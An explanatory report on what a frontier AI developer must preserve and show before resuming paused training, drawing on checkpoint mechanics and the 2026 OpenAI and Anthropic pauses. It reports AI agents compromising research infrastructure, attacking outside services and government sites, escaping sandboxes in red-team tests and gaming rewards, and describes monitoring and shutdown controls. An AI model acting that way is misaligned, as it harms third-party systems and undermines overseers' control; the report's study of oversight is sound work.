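# Conditions for resuming a paused frontier AI training programme

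## What a training pause stops, and what a restart needs

A training pause is a temporary halt to some or all of a frontier AI training programme, which is a developer's whole effort to produce its next top model, including training runs, hardware, staff, data and testing. The developer may decide to pause on its own, or a government may order it to. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both paused parts of their programmes in 2026 after models under test got into outside computer systems without permission. Both later resumed most of the work.

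Anyone who calls a pause and expects it to end needs to decide what the developer must show before training restarts and what it must preserve in the meantime. During a pause, a company can lose the ability to train models or to judge whether training is safe.

### The stages of training

A model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training repeatedly adjusts them. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Developers usually follow this with supervised fine-tuning, which is the same kind of prediction on a smaller set of examples. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

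*RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) describes pretraining and fine-tuning as drawing on a fixed outside dataset, whereas in RL the model learns from its own output. Engineers build environments for RL, each with a task, the files and tools for it, often a simulated computer, and a scorer. The difference matters for pauses because a model in RL acts, sometimes with tools that could reach real systems, while a model in pretraining only predicts text. OpenAI gave roughly this reason for ranking frontier RL runs and internal use of frontier models as its highest-risk workloads in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the post that announced its August pause.

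Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves. Companies plan to run them during training and before and after release, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. A model that passes goes first to the company's own employees and later to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls these steps internal and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next step.

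Much of the activity described above is inference, which means running a trained model for any purpose. Customers and testers need inference, and RL runs also require it because the model has to produce attempts before anything can score them.

A pause may stop any of these activities while the others continue, so readers learn little from the news that a company "has paused training" unless they know which stage stopped. In August, OpenAI paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and wrote in its newsletter that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". Its September pause covered internal inference as well as RL and lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported a narrower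 pause, which covered the riskier RL environments and some cybersecurity tests. A company can also continue training and hold back only a release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

Halting evaluation creates a problem, because tests produce the evidence needed to end the pause. OpenAI faced this problem in August, when many workloads had to wait for more secure computing environments. It moved safety and alignment work into those environments first.

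### Safety conditions and retained capacity

A safety condition is something the developer must show before training may resume, such as that a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) can contain the model inside it, or that monitors catch a certain kind of misbehaviour. Some conditions exist before any pause begins. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the level labelled Critical, regardless of plans for release. Several companies have also committed, on METR's reading of their policies, to halt development if worrying capabilities emerge before the protections are ready.

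Conditions, like pauses, apply to particular stages. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported that the training guidelines OpenAI published in late September cover only reinforcement learning and exclude both kinds of deployment. A developer could meet all of them and still have no grounds for letting its employees use the resulting model.

The other kind of requirement is retained capacity, which is whatever the developer keeps through the pause so that training can resume and somebody can judge the restart. A developer can meet either kind of requirement without meeting the other.

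In mid-August, OpenAI had its largest planned RL run on hold while smaller training runs and evaluations continued, so it clearly had the chips and staff. It had not met the safety condition because it lacked enough evidence about the model's behaviour and a sufficiently secure place to train it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the run restarted on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place.

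Suppose a developer pauses for two years, lets its computing leases lapse, and loses most of its reinforcement learning team to other employers. Outside assessors then examine its new containment system and agree that it is sound. The developer now has permission to resume the run but lacks the computing power and staff to do so.

Evaluation and monitoring fall on both sides of this separation. Losing chips delays a restart, but a developer that has lost its testers cannot show that the safety condition holds, so it must either stay paused or restart without knowing whether it does. Deleting a dangerous model for safety would also remove the developer's most realistic test of its containment. OpenAI's September recommendations include using checkpoints (saved copies) from frontier runs for this kind of test, by having them attack the company's own sandboxes to find the gaps.

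### How a checkpoint restores a run

An orderly stop is simple. Training proceeds in steps, each of which processes a batch of data and changes the weights slightly, and between steps the software can save a checkpoint to disk and release the chips. An emergency stop skips that last save, so the run loses any progress made since the previous one. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology news outlet IT之家, OpenAI has built a central emergency control that can cut off further model output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an order, without relying on each project's own shutdown code. This stops an RL run from learning, because it learns only from that output. Pretraining doesn't generate such output, so someone has to halt the training processes directly.

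Starting again takes more than the weights. Most large runs use an optimiser (the rule that turns errors into changes of the weights) from a family called Adam. For every weight *w*, Adam keeps two running averages, one of the gradient *g*, which is the direction and size of the change that the current batch favours, and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g  
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²  
w ← w − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

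Here η is the learning rate, β₁ and β₂ set how long the averages last, ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and the hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero. If the weights survive a pause but the averages do not, then on the first new step m̂ equals g and √v̂ equals the size of g, so the fraction is plus or minus one. Nearly every weight therefore moves by the full learning rate based on a single batch. In a run already under way, the steps are mostly smaller because much of the noise from batch to batch has cancelled out in m. This explains the warning in *LLMTailor* (2026) that resuming from a checkpoint without optimiser state can bring large spikes or noisy updates. *DataStates-LLM* (2026), a paper on checkpointing methods, treats that state as impossible to omit.

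Among the smaller contents of a checkpoint, *FastPersist* (2024) lists the position in the data and the learning-rate schedule. A run resumed without its data position would repeat some text and perhaps skip other text, and one resumed without the schedule would take steps of the wrong size for its stage of training. The checkpoints in *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) also hold the states of the random-number generators, which determine, for example, the order of shuffled data. The record of the data position can be large, though, because it can include a buffer of prepared material, which *ByteCheckpoint* (2024) puts at up to 20 gigabytes in one kind of video training. This buffer slows reloading on a different number of machines.

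A developer that resumes training after a long pause may well have different machines. The training software splits the optimiser state across many chips, and with the AMD system, a change in the number of chips means reshaping the pieces before the run can continue. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, avoid this by labelling each saved piece with its place in the whole model, so that a run can resume on another layout. Software versions are a harder problem. In the version they examined of PyTorch, a standard training library, one low-precision operation runs only on certain generations of NVIDIA chips, while its higher-precision equivalent falls back on a slower method. Even if everything runs, different hardware may add numbers in a different order and round them differently, so the resumed run will follow the old one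 closely but won't match it digit for digit.

The size of all this is easy to work out. Chips do most of the arithmetic with 16-bit weights for speed, but a single update is often so small that rounding would erase it, and the software therefore keeps a 32-bit master copy as well. For a model of one trillion parameters trained with Adam:

| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | Total |
|---|---|---|
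| Working weights (16-bit) | 2 | 2 TB |
| Master copy of the weights (32-bit) | 4 | 4 TB |
| Running average of gradients | 4 | 4 TB |
| Running average of squared gradients | 4 | 4 TB |
| Whole checkpoint | 14 | 14 TB |

*FastPersist* gives 14 bytes per parameter as a rule of thumb. *LLMTailor* puts a checkpoint at at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model, which also works out to at least 14 bytes per parameter. Tao and colleagues save only 12 bytes per parameter and rebuild the working weights on loading, which gives 1,863 GiB (about 2 TB) for a model of 166.7 billion parameters. The AMD team trained part of its model with Muon, an optimiser that keeps one average instead of two, so the parameters trained this way need only 10 bytes each.

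A 14-terabyte checkpoint fits on one large data-centre hard drive, and a hundred of them would take up 1.4 petabytes, which is little for a company of this kind to store. Training the same model takes far more hardware. Tao and colleagues used 512 of NVIDIA's B300 chips for a speed test with 1.2 trillion parameters, and even then had to discard and recompute intermediate results to stay within memory. A frontier run needs far more chips than that. Storage is therefore a minor expense of a pause, and the scarce resources are chips, people and tests.

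### Why RL is harder to resume

Unlike a pretraining dataset, which can be stored for a year and reused unchanged, the data for an RL run is generated as the model works in its environments. Resuming the run therefore requires the tasks, tools and scorers, including any other models that do the scoring, as well as the checkpoint. If the scorer changes, the model will learn something different, even when it restarts from the same weights and optimiser state.

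Developers often want a resumed run to differ from the one they paused. In February 2026 Anthropic found a model gaming its rewards during RL, discarded three days of training, and resumed from a checkpoint that predated the behaviour. It also changed the environments, since otherwise the model would presumably have learned the same behaviour again. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them for faults, and let those back in only after repair. OpenAI made a larger change when it restarted on 1 October, replacing the live internet with an "offline world" of stored web pages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

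Once a developer repairs the RL environments during a pause, it can no longer directly compare scores from before and after, and evidence about how the model behaved in the old environments may not apply to the new ones. If the environments were the reason for the pause, it would be a mistake to require the RL run to continue exactly as before. It makes more sense to keep the old versions on file, so that assessors can see what changed, and to test the model again in the new ones.

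### What decays while training is stopped

*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what a company could disclose before a frontier run: the start and end dates, the amount of computing, the data, the cluster and its energy source, the security measures, and the evaluators and how many weeks they will have. Belfield argues that companies already hold all of this information. The list also shows what a run brings together at one time. After a pause, these things may no longer be available together, even if each still exists somewhere.

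During a pause, wear on the chips is probably a smaller problem than leases running out, power suppliers promising the capacity to other customers, and newer chips making the old ones poor value. Idle chips also cost money every day, which gives the developer a reason to use them for other work. Keeping them ready instead raises the worry about overhang, where unused means of progress build up during a pause and could produce a sudden jump afterwards.

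During a pause, training software becomes less compatible with the libraries and drivers around it as they change, and undocumented fixes are known only to engineers. A developer can slow this by archiving the complete software environment with the checkpoint and occasionally restarting a small run to check that it still works. Software problems also build up during active training. Anthropic traced a fault that had affected some of its runs to misconfigurations in its RL software, and found further problems in code that had become messy over time.

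A developer can lose staff while keeping all its chips. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that, at the time of OpenAI's August pause, its head of safety systems and several other senior safety and ethics staff had recently left. Moving people within the company does less damage. In spring 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, rotated some researchers out of pretraining and RL, and set criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its old work. Most had met them by early summer. A team can recover from a few months of reassignment, but Anthropic's experience is weak evidence about a two-year pause.

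Tests become less useful as models improve and as test material leaks into training data. OpenAI had to build a new internal cybersecurity test after its Astra model scored 100% on an existing one and the company began to suspect contamination. A pause gives evaluators time to write new tests if they keep their jobs, computing power and access to the model.

A restart needs extra computing power for monitoring. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses computing equal to roughly 20% of the inference it monitors, though this varies widely between workloads. A monitored run on the same chips as before would therefore be slower. Security also has to improve as models become more capable. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments,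 and the agents found previously unknown flaws. After a long pause, a developer would need to retest its sandbox with the strongest model then available, even if the sandbox had passed earlier tests.

A developer needs income to fund everything else a restart requires, and that income depends heavily on the scope of the pause. OpenAI's newsletter described a cycle in which better models bring in users and revenue, and the revenue pays for the computing power behind the next generation. A halt to RL leaves existing products on sale, so the cycle continues for a while. It would weaken as rivals' products improved, and sooner if the pause also blocked new releases. Under such a pause, the developer would have to use a shrinking income to pay for idle chips and for the evaluators who might eventually clear it to restart.

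## Restarting on the developer's own evidence: the OpenAI and Anthropic pauses of 2026

A pause of a few weeks avoids most of these losses because leases stay in force, people stay in their teams, and the software hardly ages. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each briefly paused part of its programme and kept the rest running. Each restarted the paused work when its own staff judged the safeguards good enough, and neither needed anyone else's agreement.

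There is a good case for letting a developer restart on its own evidence. The engineers who built a training cluster know where it is weak and can repair a fault and test the repair within days, while an outside assessor would still be learning how the system fits together. Smaller runs that continue through the pause produce evidence about the new safeguards, which a complete stop would prevent. A company is also more likely to pause at the first sign of trouble if it expects to lose two weeks than if it expects to lose its cluster and half its researchers. OpenAI halted work twice in three months, and Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expects to have to do so again.

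The company that decides whether a restart is safe also stands to gain from it. How serious this conflict of interest is depends partly on what the company promised before it had a particular run waiting to resume.

### The written promises

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, Anthropic promised in September 2023 to manage its plans and finances so that it could support a pause in training if one proved necessary. During the pause, it would work on the missing safety measures, and customers would keep the models they already had. The promise was sensible because a company that cannot afford to stop has a strong reason to find its safeguards adequate.

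In version 3.0 of the policy, in force since 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It no longer commits to pausing if it has no significant lead over a competitor. Its pauses later that year therefore look more like case-by-case decisions than the application of a rule.

OpenAI's promise applies once a model reaches the Critical level of capability. Under the test OpenAI restated in September, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from beginning to end. The *Preparedness Framework* then requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development. *OpenAI says it paused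 AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a stricter clause that commits the company to pausing development at the threshold so that it has time to work out further protections.

A duty to have good enough safeguards allows work on the model to continue wherever they exist, while a duty to pause requires everything involving the model to stop first. OpenAI followed the looser of the two readings in August, when some Astra work continued in environments that met its new standard.

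On either reading, OpenAI defines what triggers the duty much more clearly than what ends it. It describes the triggering capability in some detail but gives no measure of "sufficiently". It leaves that judgement to people who belong to the company or sit on its board. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

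### OpenAI's pause in July and August

An incident triggered the first pause before any model had reached the threshold. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The same agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company temporarily shut down a service on which its training runs depended, then restored it with many more restrictions. OpenAI also stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, so reinforcement learning could hardly continue.

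Staff soon restored a narrower and safer way to run code. They then assessed the workloads one at a time and decided which could resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The two-week pause in RL on the latest models meant for release fell somewhere in this period. OpenAI announced that pause on 18 August, after it had ended, and did not give its start or end date. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the RL experiments on Astra-class models, measured by the chips they used, tested the new safety and security measures.

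A second cause for pausing arose on 7 August, when OpenAI announced that early results for Astra, which had played no part in the July incident, were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements and planned to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were ready. This counts in the company's favour, since its policy covered a model that had reached the Critical level, and OpenAI acted before this was confirmed on 1 September.

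The movement of chips in the following week shows how selective the restrictions were. OpenAI reported that the allocation to Astra-class models in the RL workloads it analysed fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2% and made up for about 85% of the drop. The rest follows from these three figures. If Astra-class work had been using *A* chips and other models *B*, then:

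0.172 *B* ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 *A*, so *B* ≈ 2.9 *A*

Astra-class work had therefore been taking about a quarter of this computing, but the total fell by only about 2%. This is a clear case of a company restricting one model while keeping its programme intact. By the same measure, though, RL at OpenAI barely slowed that week, as the work moved to models under lighter restrictions.

### What had to be in place in August

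OpenAI's requirements for the return of paused work concerned the training environment, the monitoring of the model, and the model's own behaviour.

OpenAI required stronger sandboxes around anything that ran code written by a model. It designed new network controls so that one compromised workload or service could not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. It required the strictest version for Astra and all cybersecurity work.

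The monitoring works in stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or piece of text, it produces. If a detector finds something worrying, larger and more expensive automated systems examine the model's tool use, any reasoning it has written out and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring detecting a concern. If the case looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams receive an urgent message. They then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a good rule because it makes pausing the default when the teams are unsure.

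OpenAI applied the requirement to all RL training and all tool-using evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model than Astra. From 7 August it also covered every use of Astra with tools. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference it covers, so the increase for a whole training run is smaller. For example, if producing attempts took 70% of a run's computing, monitoring would add 14% to the total. Experts told Forlini that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the July incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Neither expense seems large enough to deter a company of this size from pausing, though OpenAI also spoke of "great cost" and delays from the engineering work.

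Part of the monitoring relies on the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, but research by Anthropic and others has found that this reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives the model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that the company knew about the risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning. The detectors that read internal activity also provide some protection, since they don't depend on what the model writes.

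The requirement for good behaviour was the hardest to define. OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment" before its largest run went ahead. Alignment means making a model act as its developer intends and accept human oversight. Pachocki spoke of being "extremely confident" that the company understood and could measure the range of its models' capabilities, and that the models met rising standards of alignment. OpenAI also changed its training. It improved the models that score attempts so that they would catch and discourage unsafe behaviour in more kinds of task, and it trained its models to be more honest about what they had done.

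OpenAI restarted safety and alignment workloads first. On 18 August, many Astra workloads and the largest RL run were still paused. That run restarted on 28 August, no more than 39 days after the July shutdown. OpenAI did not simply restart runs from smallest to largest, because it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. Presumably it had its engineers work first on the run it valued most.

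### How much the August evidence could show

OpenAI published the results of two safety tests on 1 September, four days after the large run had restarted. The first placed tempting targets around the hardest tasks from the evaluation that led to the July incident, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. With the cybersecurity safeguards switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. In the second, an automated reviewer refused the model permission for an action. The model could stop or look for a safer way, but it failed if it retried something similar or exploited a weak configuration to get past the reviewer. Astra did not try to get past the reviewer.

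A drop from 56% to zero is a large improvement and evidence that the new training methods work, but how low the true rate is likely to be depends on the number of tests. If a model makes no attempt in 100 independent tests, its true rate could still be about 3%, because a model with that rate would pass all 100 nearly one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). A large RL run contains far more than 100 episodes, so a rate too low to show up in the tests could still produce incidents during training.

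The tests also describe Astra as it was at the time, whereas the run that restarted on 28 August was meant to produce later versions. Evidence from smaller runs has the same limit. It can show that the monitors work and that a sandbox holds the models now inside it, but the large run is meant to produce a more capable model. OpenAI's answer is to keep monitoring after the restart and stop again if something goes wrong, as it had to within a month.

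### The September pause

In September, probably on the 20th, an OpenAI research model in training gained limited access to the internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's own September report, gives 20 September, as does Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). OpenAI's later statement, which the Indian news agency ANI quotes, is consistent with that date. The company resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after its pause began, which puts the start of the pause on 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, which is wire copy, gives 2 September, probably because a zero was dropped.

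It is unclear how long most of the work stopped. OpenAI cancelled the affected run on 20 September. Condon reported for the Associated Press that the decision to halt development came hours after a separate disclosure, on Friday 25 September, about agents that had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. If the general halt began only then, it lasted about six days, and OpenAI's 11 days include the days when only that run had stopped.

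The September pause was broader than the first, covering training and evaluation of the most capable models as well as their use with tools. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". In the break-out tests that followed, the company let agents built on its models with the strongest cybersecurity skills attack isolated copies of its infrastructure. It gave the agents code and configuration details to make the test harder for the defences. Some of the flaws the agents found let them escape their sandboxes. OpenAI made repairs and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before it restarted.

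OpenAI restarted only some of its training. It kept frontier training off the live internet and said it would not resume training the model involved in the incident. Abandoning a model is a loss for a company, so that decision is the best evidence from either pause that OpenAI's review could end in a refusal.

The August safeguards only partly worked in September. According to Diario TI, the monitoring detected the behaviour in less than 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it soon afterwards. The run should have stopped automatically at that point, but it continued until staff cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later. Under the August rule, people who can't dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes should pause the activity. If this alert counted as serious, the run continued for roughly two hours too long. The central emergency control that works within 35 seconds would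 remove the delay between an order and the stop, but a person or an automated system would still have to give the order.

The rule about single failures seems to have done worse. OpenAI had designed its network controls in August so that no single compromise would open a way to the internet, but in September one configuration error was apparently enough. OpenAI then added blocks in two independent layers, which suggests that the earlier design did not really have two. In the company's defence, the access was limited and monitoring caught it quickly, which is why developers use several kinds of safeguard. Still, OpenAI had restarted its largest run on the basis of new security requirements 23 days before the incident, and its checks had missed a serious security gap.

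The evidence for the October restart was better, because OpenAI had used capable attackers to look for such gaps. The company said publicly that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors. Difficult routes could still exist, as could easy ones that the monitors would see. A long list of repaired flaws may mean that few remain or that the system had a great many to begin with. Comparing the number of new flaws found in the first and last rounds of attacks would help to show which is true. Outside reviewers had separately found weaknesses in an earlier pilot, and The Straits Times reports that the reviewers had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

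### Anthropic's repairs and its delayed start

Anthropic's August pause was smaller, covering its riskier RL environments, and lasted several weeks. In April, Anthropic had returned flagged environments to use only after they were repaired, which shows what a restart condition can look like at this scale. Such a condition is easy to apply because each environment has a known fault and someone can check that it has been fixed. It works for reward gaming, where the environment encourages the bad behaviour, but is much less useful for deciding whether a model can escape its sandbox, because that also depends on the model's abilities.

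In the autumn Anthropic delayed a training run before it had begun. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile Tech Trenches essay about the company's stock-market listing, traces the announcement to the prospectus of 26 October, where Anthropic told investors that it had recently put off pretraining a new base model for more than a month to strengthen its protection against the theft of weights. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the start would move from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, while the company improved its security and the quality of its alignment work. The words "at least" leave the company free to extend the delay if that work goes badly.

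It makes sense to finish the security work before pretraining starts, because a thief can copy the model from the first checkpoint onwards, and improvements made in January can't protect a copy stolen in December. Starting late also disrupts a training programme less than other kinds of pause, since there is no half-finished run to save and restore. Anthropic still released two models on 9 November, in the middle of the delay, although it held some newer models back from general release until it had better classifiers for detecting misuse.

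Amodei also announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. The pause has a fixed length, so nobody has to decide when to end it, but Anthropic again decides which research counts as safety work. The distinction is often hard to draw, since a better method for scoring attempts in RL, for example, could make a model both safer and more capable.

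The critic's main complaint is that outsiders can't verify any of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date in November or will see pretraining begin, and the company alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough. Tech Trenches does concede that Anthropic probably moved something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Securities law therefore gives some assurance that the delay was real, but not that the resulting safeguards are sufficient, because the company made no measurable claim about them that could turn out false.

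### Which conditions were public before the restart

The timing of each announcement helps show how much the company was committing itself in advance and how much it was explaining a decision it had already made.

| Work restarted or delayed | What the developer had published beforehand | What it published afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: RL on models meant for release, after two weeks | A general duty to have sufficient safeguards for Critical models | New requirements for isolation, monitoring and alignment (18 August) |
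| OpenAI: largest RL run, 28 August | The requirements of 18 August, with no pass mark for alignment | Results of Astra's behaviour tests (1 September) |
| OpenAI: frontier RL and internal inference, 1 October | Confidence in "additional safeguards", and guidelines for RL training | The attacks on its own infrastructure and the repairs (23 October) |
| OpenAI: live internet access in frontier training, still off | Better safeguards, of a kind it has not specified | Nothing yet |
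| Anthropic: next pretraining run, planned for January | Better security and alignment, and a wait of at least six weeks | Nothing yet |

The largest RL run is OpenAI's strongest example, because the company published the kinds of safeguard and evidence it wanted ten days before the restart. But OpenAI also wrote that it had held its larger runs back "while we established higher bars" for their training environments, so it was still setting the standard while the run was on hold. OpenAI might have kept the run on hold for months if the tests had gone badly, but outsiders can't know, because it never said publicly what test result would count as a failure.

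OpenAI has a reasonable defence for July. Its staff could hardly have written a restart condition for a kind of incident they had not foreseen, and a list drawn up in 2025 might have led them to check the wrong things. The company admitted in August that it needed an approach that went beyond the current *Preparedness Framework*. Part of the silence in October can also be excused, because the agents had found a flaw in software that many other companies use, and publishing it before a fix was ready would have exposed them all.

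These reasons don't apply to the whole autumn. By late September OpenAI had been through one restart and knew roughly what the next would involve. It could have named the attacks its infrastructure had to withstand, and how quickly a run had to stop after an alert, without revealing any flaws. The public learned the test results 22 days after training resumed. Diario TI notes that OpenAI will keep the ban on live internet access until its safeguards justify wider access, and that the company has not said which improvements would be enough.

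The July incident also weakens the argument that developers should decide because they know their own systems best. OpenAI staff told a security conference that the agents had been working together for months before the attack, apparently without employees noticing. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Forlini that closely monitoring agents' logs was elementary. OpenAI had been monitoring only the workloads it considered most dangerous. Its engineers knew more than any outsider about how the cluster worked, but they did not know what was happening on it and had no reason to look until something went wrong.

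This reflects a disagreement about where the risk comes from. Amodei argues that it depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. Anthropic's good example should then spread. He tells recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to let rival employers know, and says those employers often take an interest in the practice after a few candidates mention it. If he is right about the risk, a short pause for better engineering is the correct response to an incident, and the people who do the engineering are well placed to end the pause.

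Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but he doubts that good operations and moderate caution will be enough for much stronger ones, and he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. The events of 2026 can't settle that, because engineers could still catch and contain the models involved. They do support Amodei on a narrower point, since both companies found and fixed real faults during their pauses. Even so, Amodei does not want to rely on each company's judgement alone. He has asked Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer, compared with the 14 days his own company has chosen.

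## Restart conditions set in advance and judged from outside

Amodei's request to Congress assumes, by contrast, that the conditions for a restart should be set before the pause begins, and that someone other than the developer should decide whether the developer has met them. Amodei runs a frontier AI company, yet he writes, in a line Mowshowitz quotes, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

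One reason to set restart conditions in advance and have outsiders judge them is that the developer has a conflict of interest. It can calculate what each day of a paused large run costs it, whereas the harm from a bad restart is uncertain and would fall largely on other people. The operators of the services that OpenAI's agents attacked in July had no vote on when the company resumed its runs.

Companies also tend to change restart criteria when they set them during a pause. OpenAI raised its requirements in August while its largest run was on hold, whereas Anthropic had weakened its own in February by dropping its pledge to pause. The result can be too lenient even if everyone is honest. Suppose a safety test wrongly passes an unsafe model one time in five, and the developer adjusts the training after each failure and tries again, up to five times. If the adjustments never make the model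 safer, it still has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of passing at least once. An outside judge who knew about the earlier failures would give the pass less weight, but the public may hear only about the pass.

A developer that can't tell whether its competitors are still paused has a reason to restart early. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, and that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Promises to slow down together have the same weakness. Anthropic once offered to slow down if every rival did, and Tech Trenches dismissed this as a pledge the company would never have to keep, since at least one rival would always refuse. An outside body with access to all the developers could at least confirm which of them had stopped.

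Company policies seem to cover stopping better than restarting, based on METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve policies. Nine state conditions for halting deployment, and eight (those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft and NVIDIA) state conditions for halting development. The second figure may now be too high, because it counts Anthropic's policy from before its February rewrite. Restart conditions are not among the nine elements METR compared, so it gives no figure for how many policies have them. The halting clauses do imply a minimal condition for restarting, because a stop caused by missing protections presumably ends when they are ready, but this leaves open who decides when that is.

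### Coordinated pausing

Three years before the 2026 pauses, Alaga and Schuett (2023) of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, proposed a scheme for the whole industry in *Coordinated pausing*. The scheme begins with evaluations for dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in software or helping to develop a biological weapon. When a model fails a set of these evaluations, its developer stops training it, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and delays scheduled training runs. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, restricts access to those already in use, and holds back related research that could help others build such models.

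Next, other developers learn of the failure from the first developer, a public announcement or a third party. They stop the same kinds of work on their own similar models. Meanwhile, the first developer isolates the failed model, strengthens its protection against theft, studies why it failed and tries to make it safer.

Before resumption, the scheme requires that someone has analysed the dangerous capability, that adequate precautions are in place, and that "certain safety thresholds are reached", so the passage of time alone is never enough. But Alaga and Schuett put no number on the thresholds in their outline of the scheme. They say that defining how bad a result must be to count as a failure, or how alike two models must be to count as similar, is beyond their scope. They call the danger threshold one of the most important parts of the scheme and one of the hardest.

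Some unresolved questions would soon cause problems. The scheme stops fine-tuning and RL on the failed model but also lists both as ways to make that model safer, so it needs an exemption for repair work and someone to decide which training counts as repair. It is also unclear when other developers may resume. If they have to wait for the first company's repairs, one slow company can delay the whole industry. Letting each developer resume based on its own evidence would avoid this, but someone would have to judge that evidence in each case.

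The test for restarting has to measure safeguards, so it can't be the same as the test for stopping. A model that can break into well-defended systems will usually still be able to do so after the pause, because the developer has improved the safeguards around it, and perhaps its behaviour, without removing the skill. OpenAI restarted its largest run in August and confirmed four days later that Astra was at the Critical level. If a model had to pass the evaluation it failed before training could resume, that run might never have restarted.

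Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in what makes a developer comply. The voluntary version relies on public pressure. The 2026 pauses came closest to this version, although OpenAI paused in July and September after incidents rather than failed evaluations. In the contractual version, developers agree among themselves to pause under stated conditions, and a company that breaks a binding promise could be sued for damages. In the auditor version, one organisation evaluates several developers' models, and the developers all agree to pause if any model fails. In the legal version, the law requires both the evaluations and the pause, probably with fines for developers that don't comply.

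I think the auditor version is the most useful of those that need no new law, since the auditor already knows what the failed model did and could apply the restart tests equally to everyone. It also eases Alaga and Schuett's main legal worry, antitrust law. Competitors who agree to stop making something can look like a cartel, and having a third party pass on the warning reduces their direct dealings with each other. Experts also seem to prefer an outsider. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but few supported having one laboratory scrutinise another.

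### A safety case for a training run

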